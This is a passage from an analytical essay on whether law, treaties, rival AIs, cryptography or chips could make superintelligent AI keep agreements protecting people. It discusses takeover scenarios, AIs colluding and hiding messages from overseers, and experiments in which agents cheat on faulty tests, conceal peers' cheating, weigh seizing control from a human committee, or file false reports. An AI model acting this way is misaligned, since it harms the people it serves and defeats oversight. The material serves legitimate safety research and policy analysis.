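The gains from trade also have to be large enough. If trade earned the AI only 0.1 a year, peace would be worth 4 to it and a successful attack would be worth 5, so it would again prefer to attack. Salib and Goldstein are fairly optimistic about this because they think people may keep a comparative advantage in some work for longer than many expect. Yudkowsky's objection that theft may be more profitable than trade applies to their argument as much as to Thompson's.

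In this scheme, courts only enforce individual trades, and the prospect of more trade is supposed to keep the peace. No court could enforce a contract in which people and AIs promised not to destroy each other, since a breach would leave nobody to bring a suit. Enforcing trades requires much less of the state. If an AI takes payment for a drug design and delivers nothing, a court can order a refund, and officials can seize some of the AI's computing power if it refuses. An AI with property also has something to lose, which is one reason to think it needs rights before the law can usefully impose duties on it.

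The officials still have to be able to carry out the order. States can control corporations because they can arrest the people who run them and freeze the companies' accounts. An AI that kept copies of itself in several countries and could defend the computers it ran on might ignore a court. Salib and Goldstein's model is about AIs with moderate power, and it fits the years when states are still stronger.

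Property rights could also shorten those years. Suppose AIs begin with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 30% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. They would own half of all wealth after about twenty years without breaking any contracts. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights are not a cure-all and that a catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways.

### Could an AI rely on human promises?

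The courts would also have to bind people. An AI cannot currently sue anyone, so a developer that wanted to make a binding promise to one would have to involve other people. It could pay money into a foundation, a legal body with no owners, whose directors would have a duty to spend it for the AI's benefit if the AI kept its side of the deal. A trust would work in much the same way. American law already lets people leave money in trust for a pet, which can't sue either, and lets someone else go to court to enforce the trust.

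A legislature could go further and charter a trust by statute, with its own funds and a legal duty to honour deals with AIs. The trust could then survive the developer's bankruptcy or sale. All these devices remove the money from the developer's control early, so that the developer can't change its mind once the AI has done its part.

The AI would still have to believe that the foundation or trust existed. Most of what it knows about the outside world comes from the developer's training data or whatever the developer lets it read, so an invented foundation could look exactly like a real one. Developers could build a public record of keeping such promises, but the AI would have to trust that record too.

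The developer might also retrain the AI after the deal and change its goals, in which case the payment may go to a successor that wants something quite different. The trust could require the developer to store the original model and ask it how to spend the money. But the trustees would presumably refuse to buy it anything dangerous, so the promise would be worth much less to an AI that wanted power.

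A legislature that charters a trust can also abolish it, so an AI would have more reason to be confident if people stood to lose valuable future trade by cheating. This is why Salib and Goldstein put more weight on repeated trade than on a grant of protection.

To see how much credibility matters, suppose a deal would be worth 40 to an AI if people kept it, and the AI could instead try to seize power, with a 10% chance of gaining 150. The attempt is worth 15, so the AI should take the deal if it thinks people are at least 37.5% likely to keep their word (0.375 × 40 = 15). If its chance of seizing power doubles to 20%, the attempt is worth 30 and that likelihood must be at least 75%. If its chance is 27% or more, the attempt is worth more than the deal, even if people are certain to keep their word. So a foundation or trust would be most useful early on, when the AI is weak enough to need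 its protection.

### Stopping a superintelligence before anyone builds it

Governments that doubted they could control a superintelligence might agree not to build one. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty for this purpose. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later.

According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft treaty would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Inspectors would monitor any training run above 10²² FLOP, and the treaty would ban any above 10²⁴. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the proposed limit. The draft would also restrict research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train and require owners of large groups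 of AI chips to keep them at monitored sites.

A government that suspected a violation could first ask for a short-notice inspection, and the suspected government would have five days to respond to an inquiry. An Executive Council could then order extra monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware or call for sanctions. If there was credible evidence that someone was trying to build a superintelligence, members could restrict trade, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could launch a cyber or military attack on the facility. They would have to limit the damage, explain their reasons publicly and end the attack once the facility stopped its work.

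The Council decides by unanimous consensus, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. If either broke the treaty, it could presumably block a ruling against itself. The other would then have to act on its own evidence, as the draft allows. Inspectors would make a violation easier to prove, but the deterrent would be the harm these two countries could do each other. They could act together against a smaller country with overwhelming strength.

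*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments would threaten each other in this way even without a treaty. It calls the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, because the country might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate them. The sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre.

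This is a version of the preventive attack in Fearon's model, but it targets only an AI project, so it might do far less damage than a war. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the major AI powers are already in this position. To keep the situation stable, they advise governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside the data centres.

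Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A government can see a missile launch, but it may not know that a rival's researchers have found a much better way to train AI. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count setting escalation thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which have no neat technical solution. Sabotage may also only delay a project, and the victim could retaliate.

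A threat of sabotage is believable only if the sabotage is likely enough to work. As a rough example, suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival's project will lead to the government's subjection, which it counts as a loss of 100. Sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing this but also a 10% chance of starting a war, which the government counts as a loss of 80. On average, sabotage prevents a loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 and causes a loss of 0.1 × 80 = 8, so the threat is believable. If the rival spreads its computers over many sites and the chance of success falls to 30%, sabotage prevents a loss of only 6 and is no longer worth the risk.

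The threats in MIRI's draft and in mutual assured AI malfunction both target governments and companies. America and China, much like Genoa's two clans, can do each other great harm, and each has cities and an economy to lose. Both plans are meant to prevent a party stronger than any state from coming into existence, and they have to work every time. Neither would make a superintelligence keep an agreement.

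### Could states defeat an AI that already exists?

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a hostile AI had already spread to computers around the world. He assumes that the AI can survive without human maintenance and threatens all of humanity, so extreme measures might be justified.

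One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics on the ground. At full strength, a pulse induces about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to ruin many small components. But a metal-sided building with no windows weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may be well protected in this way. Nobody can know how much equipment would fail without trying it.

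The pulse is also strong only over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions, with pauses between them while the atmosphere recovered. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. The pulses could also wreck the power grids and communications that people needed to fight the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or good backups, people might end up worse off than the AI. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable.

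Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. The easiest target may be the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine are headquartered in the United States. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, as stored copies of the records expired. People would find the internet very hard to use, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

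Governments could instead order the largest network operators to stop directing traffic to one another, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States. Governments could also cut physical connections by disabling the 10 to 20 busiest internet exchanges and key groups of undersea cables. This would probably disrupt most traffic, but there are more than a thousand exchanges in total, and satellites and private lines would still work. Even a complete shutdown would leave the AI running on the computers it had already reached, and people would have to find and remove it without the internet. Hospitals, banks, power companies and armies would lose the internet too.

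Vermeer's remaining option is to use specialised AI against the hostile one. He describes "digital vermin" that would copy themselves across computers and use up the processing power the hostile AI needed, and hunter programs that would find and delete it. These might do less damage than the other options, but nobody has shown that they would work against a sophisticated opponent, and they could also get out of control.

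He finds that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. His analysis is preliminary, and he deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and any attempt to deter the AI or bargain with it. Cutting the power might well be enough against an AI confined to a few known buildings. States therefore have a much better chance if they catch the AI before it spreads, and stronger defences would give them more time.

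*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses another, more hopeful RAND paper on protecting important infrastructure from a superintelligence. If such defences worked, they would also protect people from a hostile government or company that controlled a superintelligence.

### The balance in late 2026

Recent tests by the British government's AI Security Institute suggest that strong defences are hard to maintain. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

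The institute then built a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that building it took five months and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

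| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. A military command network would be a harder target, and its defenders could use the same models to find its weaknesses first. But the institute's chief executive had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". To punish a breach, a state needs its communications and weapons to work, and an AI that can break into well-protected networks makes that less likely.

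States may also have less time to react. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

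The size of the effect is uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the new pace was 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and it was only 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Progress on well-defined tasks is also a poor measure of who would win a conflict. If the pace doubled in the tripwire example, so that the AI's chance of winning rose by two percentage points a month instead of one, the alarm would have to go off by the time that chance reached 56.5% instead of 59.5%.

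A government would need good information to set such an alarm, and most of it belongs to the companies. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for such risks.

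The United States could give its government the power to learn more about advanced AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

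Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If AI development is moving at twice its earlier pace, that delay would allow as much progress as three years did before. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 American specialists in three rounds in early 2025. They doubted that Congress would act soon, had limited hopes for most of the legal measures they considered, and became more sceptical as the survey went on.

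For now, AI developers' computers are in buildings that governments could enter or cut off from the power grid. Governments therefore probably have much more physical power than any AI, even as they lose their lead in computer security. The main things they lack are the legal authority to inspect the companies and an agreed plan for what to do if they find something alarming.

### States that depend on AI

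Governments might respond to stronger AI by using more of it themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend this, arguing that AI weapons and the careful use of AI in military command are increasingly essential to a country's strength. A country that refused might be unable to defend its networks against AI hackers or keep up with rivals that used AI.

But a state that depends on AI has more to lose by punishing it. In Thompson's game, punishment was worthwhile when people lost 50 from a theft and only 20 from punishing it. If the AI also ran the tax office, the hospitals and the air defences, people might lose 60 from shutting it down, and the government would do better to put up with the theft. The AI could become too useful to punish by doing its work well, without threatening anyone.

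The state may also need the AI's cooperation to enforce anything. If AI systems gather the evidence, pass on orders and operate the weapons, they might conceal a breach by another AI or fail to carry out the response. Using several systems helps only if they don't all fail together. Suppose a government relies on two, either of which could stop a breach, and each has a 30% chance of siding with the violator. If the two are independent, the chance that both do is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they are copies of the same model, it could be close to 30%.

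To stay independent, a government could buy AI from competing developers, train people to run essential services by hand, and keep some weapons and communications off any network an AI could reach. All this costs money, and manual systems are slower. Two rival governments might both prefer to keep people in charge of their weapons, yet each might automate for fear that the other would do so first. They could sign a treaty against automating, but each would have to check that the other wasn't doing it secretly.

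A government that relied only on human staff might not notice a sophisticated AI breaking the agreement until it was too late to respond. If it used other AIs to keep watch, its ability to enforce the agreement would depend on whether those AIs were loyal to the government.

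## Would AI systems enforce an agreement that protects people?

Governments may be unable to match a superintelligent AI, but a group of other AIs could. If ten AIs were about equally strong, nine of them could easily defeat a tenth that broke an agreement. In Thompson's game, rival AIs restrained one another just by giving people somewhere else to go. To enforce an agreement, they would have to do more than that and take risks to protect people. They might prefer to join the AI that broke the agreement in stealing from people.

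The economist Robin Hanson thinks powerful AIs could have a selfish reason to protect people. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares choosing what kind of robots to build with choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so he mostly needs the locals to obey the law and leave his savings alone, and it matters much less whether they share his values. Hanson argues people should want the same from robots far more capable than themselves. If the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves", he expects people to live comfortably on their savings, because even a small share of such a rich world would buy a great deal.

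His follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, explains why the robots might not abolish that law. Hanson quotes his 1994 essay, which imagines short people killing all the tall people. They could perhaps do it, but blond people might be next, and nobody knows where it would end. A society could also rob its retirees today, but organising the robbery would take effort, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. One successful robbery would make the next easier to organise. Victims with many ties to the rest of society would hear of the plan early and could suggest robbing someone else.

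*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a reply to Hanson on LessWrong, describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Weingast's citizens, who keep their rights by resisting together, make a similar promise on a small scale. Anyone who wants to overturn the law must secretly recruit a majority, and everyone he approaches has a reason to report him. This obstacle doesn't depend on human kindness. But people may also spare the weak out of compassion or conformity, which AIs might lack. Peaceful human societies therefore don't show how well law would work without those motives.

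### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, develops a similar argument in *The case for AI property rights*. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could amend the constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would wonder whether they were next, and would stop working and investing.

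Assadi's example of the effects of confiscation is Russia under "War Communism", when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so confiscation can't have caused all of the decline.

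Assadi therefore wants AIs to have property rights, so that they too would have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein make a similar proposal, but Assadi doesn't assume that AIs will want to hire people. Under his proposal, people could live off the land and shares they own without working. If he is right, people would still be safe after machines had replaced all human labour, which is when Thompson's arrangements fail.

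Suppose people own 10% of all wealth and ten equally strong AIs own 9% each. If the AIs take the people's share and split it equally, each goes from 9% to 10%. Each AI comes out ahead on average unless this raises its own risk of losing everything by at least 10 percentage points, because a 90% chance of keeping 10% has an expected value of 9%. If people own only 1%, each AI starts with 9.9%, and a 1-point increase in risk is enough to deter it.

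The risk of ruin needed to deter each AI from robbing people equals the share of everything that people own, however many AIs there are. If people owned half of everything, they would be safe only if robbing them gave each AI a 50% risk of ruin. This deterrent, like the French nuclear force, works best for a side that has little worth taking.

The fear of being robbed next may also deter AIs less than it seems to. Suppose that after robbing people, nine of the AIs rob the tenth, and each is equally likely to be the victim. An AI then has a 10% chance of losing its 10 and a 90% chance of ending up with 11.1, so on average it still has 10. A second robbery should worry an AI that expects to be among the weakest, or one that minds losses more than it values gains. The others would have to be deterred by the damage the first robbery does to the economy. If that robbery made everyone invest less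 and reduced all wealth by a tenth, each AI would be back to 9, with no gain. So Assadi's argument depends heavily on how much a theft from people alone would damage an economy of AIs.

### When would AIs do better without us?

Assadi describes three conditions under which AIs could gain by replacing the present system of property. One is that a single AI becomes stronger than everyone else combined, so that it has no partners it might frighten and no one it needs to fear.

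Assadi puts the chance of a sudden, self-sustaining jump in AI software at 5–10%. In his model, progress keeps accelerating if software efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of total research effort, and fizzles out if it doubles less than once. He thinks recent data make the two outcomes about equally likely. He lowers his estimate because AIs that improved this quickly would have to rely on the chips they already had and produce their own data. He last revised the essay in January 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The acceleration METR found is a reason to put the chance higher, although it doesn't show that progress could keep accelerating without more chips.

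The argument also fails if AIs become far better than people at coordinating. Property rights help their owners avoid constant fights over who gets what. AIs that could settle this among themselves could rob people and trust one another to stop there. Assadi doubts that they will coordinate so well, because he expects hidden information and commitment problems to remain. He points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. An AI that several others built to enforce their deals might contain a back door.

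His remaining condition is that AIs reserve property rights for AIs. An AI could then rob people without making other AIs fear for their own property. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* warns that such a clear boundary gives robbers an obvious place to stop, and recommends many different kinds of robots, mixtures of robots and humans, and plenty of trade and friendship between them. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson similarly proposes making the difference between "them" and "us" less noticeable and using the same institutions to keep the peace with both. Assadi adds that denying AIs rights would unite them against people, as slavery has sometimes united slaves in revolt.

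This advice is hard to reconcile with a treaty between humanity and AIs, which would draw the line that Hanson wants to blur. Many ordinary contracts between individual people and individual AIs would blur it, but then nobody would have promised people a half share.

### Property for AIs only

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to make agreements that protect each other but not people. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their book, describes two AIs that agree to leave each other's belongings alone. Their agreement doesn't need to recognize that people own most of the Earth. If one AI then robs people, the other won't consider it a thief, just as you wouldn't distrust a man for taking eggs from a hen. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds for honesty, in which case they wouldn't need to judge each other by how they treated people.

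The supplement compares human ownership in a world of superintelligences to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. It would be strange to expect the mice to keep control, even if nobody could say exactly how they would lose it.

Assadi thinks such comparisons overlook language. Following the writer Katja Grace, he argues that we don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, we might pay them to clean the inside of pipes. AIs can already talk to people. He also thinks that two parties can differ enormously in sophistication and still respect each other's property, provided they began under the same law. For example, Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though he may never understand its contracts or software.

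But a government stronger than Amazon protects the ice cream man. The example shows that the weak can be safe under a strong enforcer, but it doesn't show what Amazon would do without one.

In the interview, Filan raised the case of pigs, which can in some sense understand not wanting to die. People eat them without worrying that an AI might one day follow their example. Assadi replied that pigs don't observe any rule against killing, and that most people have never considered that AIs might judge them, whereas AIs will know from the start that better AIs are coming. He conceded that his argument would be much weaker if people were going around killing AIs.

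### Would AIs spare owners who do nothing?

Filan mainly objected that people in Assadi's future produce nothing, so AIs could agree to rob only those who do no useful work, and every working AI would feel safe. Assadi answered that AIs that are useful today will later become obsolete. If an older model helps to rob people for being useless, it sets a precedent that newer models can apply to it once it too is living off its savings.

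This requires AIs to keep becoming obsolete. Filan suggested that AIs may be much easier to upgrade than people, and that progress might eventually reach a limit. Some AIs would then have no reason to fear obsolescence. He imagined these AIs doing 60% of the work and weaker ones doing the other 40%. Assadi thought the weaker ones might still protect people by refusing to work for the same wages after a robbery, or by threatening to destroy their own computers if they were attacked.

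Suppose people own property worth one year of the world's output. If AI systems stole it, a strike that stopped 40% of all work would have to last two and a half years before the lost output equaled the value of the stolen property. If people owned a tenth as much, three months would be enough. So a strike, like the fear of being next, protects a small human share much better than a large one.

Filan pointed out that the best AIs could also rob the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers. Human conquerors can't turn the people they conquer into copies of themselves. Assadi replied that small, cheap models may always be better for simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the winners would end up having to build more of them.

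The reply about obsolescence seems to me the most useful part of Assadi's case, because it gives even a selfish AI a reason to care about owners who can't work. But an AI that fears its successors has other options, such as stopping anyone from building them. The reply also works only if the AI believes that newer AIs will treat its conduct towards people as a precedent, and they might instead treat an older AI differently from people.

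### What happened under colonial rule

European empires were rivals, yet they often kept agreements with one another while taking other people's land. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, they agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. No African ruler took part, and an African king could not have relied on the law between empires to protect him. In 1900, eight powers marched on Beijing together, and fourteen years later they began fighting one another in the First World War. Weak states sometimes survived as buffers between rivals. Siam stayed independent between British and French colonies, although it lost territory to both.

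Assadi argues that conquerors rarely took everything. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule. The Mongols reportedly planned to kill the Chinese and turn the country into pasture, until their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. But these conquerors wanted taxes or obedience from the people they defeated, so their restraint is better evidence for Olson's theory of the patient ruler than for the safety of owners who produce nothing.

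The United States took much more from the Cherokees. Assadi says that President Jefferson wanted them to adopt modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest in a partly forced sale. President Jackson later broke the government's treaties and removed them altogether. Assadi considers the removal irrational, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and the later wars cost more. When Filan pointed out that Jefferson's plan also took a lot, Assadi agreed, and said it had been economically rational, though not necessarily just. Under a treaty that promised people half of all resources, taking as much as Jefferson planned to would already be a serious breach.

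Filan also worried about chain reactions. If each of 100 AIs independently had a 0.5% chance of robbing people, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one would do it. Once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi suggested that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. The US government didn't stop those settlers, even though it was much stronger than they were.

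Assadi accepts Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything was rational. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. In his account, its small population gradually lost most of its technology, and Europeans who arrived around 1800 found no authorities to negotiate with. Colonists killed many of the Aboriginal Tasmanians, and the government sent most of the survivors to a smaller island, where many died. Assadi expects AI to be different because the gap between humans and AI systems will open gradually, and they will already share a legal system.

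Parts of this account are disputed. Assadi notes the disagreement over whether the Tasmanians had lost the ability to make fire. He calls them practically extinct, but thousands of people today trace their descent from them. Negotiation was also possible. In 1831 the government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, promised the Aboriginal leader Mannalargenna that his people could stay in their own district if they stopped attacking settlers. Nobody could enforce that promise, and the government exiled them anyway. Mannalargenna died on Flinders Island in 1835.

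### Would the AIs collude?

Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent AIs from uniting against them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that collusion is hardest when there are many different AIs, they communicate little, they don't deal with each other repeatedly, and a single defector can ruin the plan. Developers can create these conditions, for example by having several AIs propose plans, rewarding others for finding faults, and restricting which systems can exchange messages.

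Suppose ten AIs check a plan, and each has a 90% chance of keeping quiet about a hidden danger. If their choices are independent, all ten keep quiet 35% of the time. With thirty AIs, this falls to 4%. Extra copies of the same model would help much less, as with the systems a government relies on.

A single honest AI can expose a lie, but defending people by force would take many AIs. In the example where people own 10% of all wealth, suppose that strength is proportional to wealth. If six of the ten AIs attack and the other four defend people, the attackers win with 54% of the strength against 46%. If only five attack, they lose with 45% against 55%. People would therefore need at least half of the AIs to fight for them. Drexler's proposal is about getting trustworthy answers from AIs, and it is much more convincing as a way to detect a breach than as a way to punish one.

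*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a LessWrong post, argues that AIs could unite against people even if they disliked each other. Its analogy is a tribe that offers to help one of two rival colonial powers against the other. The offer is good, but the two powers talk to each other far more often than either talks to the tribe. The rival soon learns of the offer and makes a better one, and the tribe loses. Superintelligent AIs could similarly agree on terms among themselves before people had made their case. They might also hide messages in ordinary text, or predict one another well enough to cooperate without messages.

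A commenter objected that AIs whose goals partly matched ours could form a coalition around people, while the rest formed a weaker alliance of convenience. This is possible, but only if alignment partly succeeds.

Drexler's safeguards are also hard to combine with Assadi's. Drexler wants to limit what AIs know and whom they can talk to. Assadi wants AIs to own property, choose their work and sign contracts, which they could hardly do without talking freely. Making AIs more like independent citizens who could defend people also makes it easier for them to conspire.

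### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can test whether today's AI models act against a member of their own group, though the results can't show how superintelligent AIs would behave. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) set up 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model and a fourth member that followed a script. Each agent had a programming task with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. In a third of the teams, the fourth member announced that it had cheated and that everyone did.

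Two Claude models told the user about the cheat in 87–97% of their reports, compared with 0–20% for the other five models. One of those five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never read the message, so loyalty doesn't explain its silence. The other four usually read it, but they also cheated often themselves, which may have made them less inclined to report anyone. Telling agents that a human auditor was reading the team's chat hardly changed the overall reporting rate (31% against 29%).

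One AI's cheating can also lead others to cheat. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time when the fourth member kept quiet, 98% after that member admitted cheating, and 45% after that member described solving the task honestly. If a breach goes unpunished, some of the AIs that were supposed to punish it might therefore join in.

In tests, AI agents have refused to take part in violations more consistently than they have reported them, and refusal alone leaves people to stop violators without AI help. *Avalon-M1* (2026) tested agents at different stages of training with collective rewards. Across 300 runs with 2,400 agents, none took control away from a human committee, although 88–98% considered it. After 50 training steps, every run produced at least one complaint to an independent inspector, but from step 100 onwards, at most 7% of runs produced a complaint or a petition to the committee.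 In another test, at least 99% of engineer agents refused to sign a false safety report at every stage of training. The share that also told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, then recovered to 68%.

Enforcing an agreement also burdens the enforcer, so each AI has an incentive to leave it to the others. Economists study this problem with public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a pool that benefits everyone. People usually contribute more when they can pay to punish those who contribute too little. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered AI agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

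*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose in each round whether to join a group whose members could punish one another. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), traditional models in that experiment contributed 69–94%, while models trained to reason at length contributed only 27–63% and explicitly reasoned their way to free-riding. These models are now old, but the reasoning models' lower cooperation is a bad sign.

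Whether AIs favour one another seems to depend partly on what they have seen. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, placed agents in about 4,400 small societies with arbitrary group labels and had them share points for ten rounds. The agents favoured their own group because they had watched its members favour each other. When Chen showed them a history of equal treatment, the favouritism almost disappeared. Agents that punished by withholding points also targeted the individual offender, not the offender's whole group. This is encouraging for Hanson's plan to put people and AIs under one law from the start. But some models may already treat people and AIs differently. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models most strongly favoured the consensus of other AIs, though they did not discount a human consensus.

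AIs can also misuse the power to enforce. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated agents that competed to market products, run chatbots or catch fish from a shared lake. Half were well behaved. In one version, the other half had learned from bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these tasks. Agents could report rule-breakers, and at first any report removed the accused from the simulation.

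The badly trained agents filed false reports against their competitors. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, badly trained agents mostly reported real offences, because overfishing reduced their own catch. If superintelligent AIs behaved like this, they would punish a breach of an agreement that protects people only when the breach also hurt the AIs.

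Ye and Steinhardt then had a small separate model check reports, and gave each agent a reputation that determined how much its reports counted. In their best system, an agent with v accurate reports and f false ones has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how harshly the system treats false reports. Every agent starts at 2/3, or 0.67. With k = 3, one false report lowers this to 0.33 and a second lowers it to 0.17. An agent needs six accurate reports to make up for the first, and eighteen to make up for both.

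The table compares this system with the original one when the bad agents were the badly trained ones. A score of 1 means a system did no better than removing agents at random.

| Simulation | Remove anyone reported | Check reports and track reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 1.33 | 2.76 |
| Chatbots | 1.10 | 2.39 |
| Fishing | 3.14 | 4.47 |

The improved system still relies on a model to judge which reports are true. Ye and Steinhardt warn that a sophisticated agent could target this model, a risk their simulations don't test. A superintelligent AI accused of a breach would have a strong reason to try, and people could replace the model as judge only if they could understand the evidence.

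## Could chips, cryptography or physical limits do the enforcing?

A superintelligent AI might deceive a human inspector, a court or another AI, but no amount of intelligence would let it send a signal faster than light or find a valid proof that two plus two is five. This makes hardware and mathematics attractive as enforcers. They could constrain an AI much more intelligent than the people who designed the constraints, provided it has no way around them.

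Unlike a threat of punishment, a lock makes a breach less likely to succeed. In the running example, an enforcer with a 10% chance of punishing a breach had to threaten a loss of 2.6 times the stakes. If a lock gave the AI's attempt only a 10% chance of success, its expected gain would fall from 0.26 to 0.026 times the stakes, and the same enforcer would need to threaten a loss of only 0.26 times the stakes. The AI would gain nothing by trying to breach a perfect lock.

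### How a chip could enforce a rule

Large AI models run on specialised chips. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each of these chips in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could block anything that broke a set of rules. If someone tried to open the case, a circuit would wipe the secret keys inside and could also disable the chip permanently.

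The researchers designed the system, called FlexHEG, for rival governments that want to check one another's AI projects without giving away secrets. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), compares ways to build it, from software changes to custom hardware.

A processor could count the computation used to train a model and stop the training at an agreed limit, but it could not detect what people meant to do with the results. A search for security flaws may involve the same computation whether the searcher wants to repair them or exploit them.

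A limit on training would also come too late for a superintelligence that already existed. An off-switch would still work, as long as the AI ran on chips that had one. The switch can't rely on a signal to stop, because the chip's owner controls which signals reach it. Instead, the chip needs a licence that expires, so that it stops unless someone keeps renewing it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a design with thousands of small security circuits in every chip. Each circuit goes through the same steps:

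1. It generates a random number and sends it to the authority that issues licences.
2. If the authority approves, it signs that number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to a stored allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the circuit shuts off a small part of the chip that the rest depends on.

Because the number is new each time, an old licence won't work again. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. Petrie points out that having many circuits helps the defender. An attacker usually has to find only one weak point, but to use a locked chip they would have to get past most of the circuits without damaging the chip.

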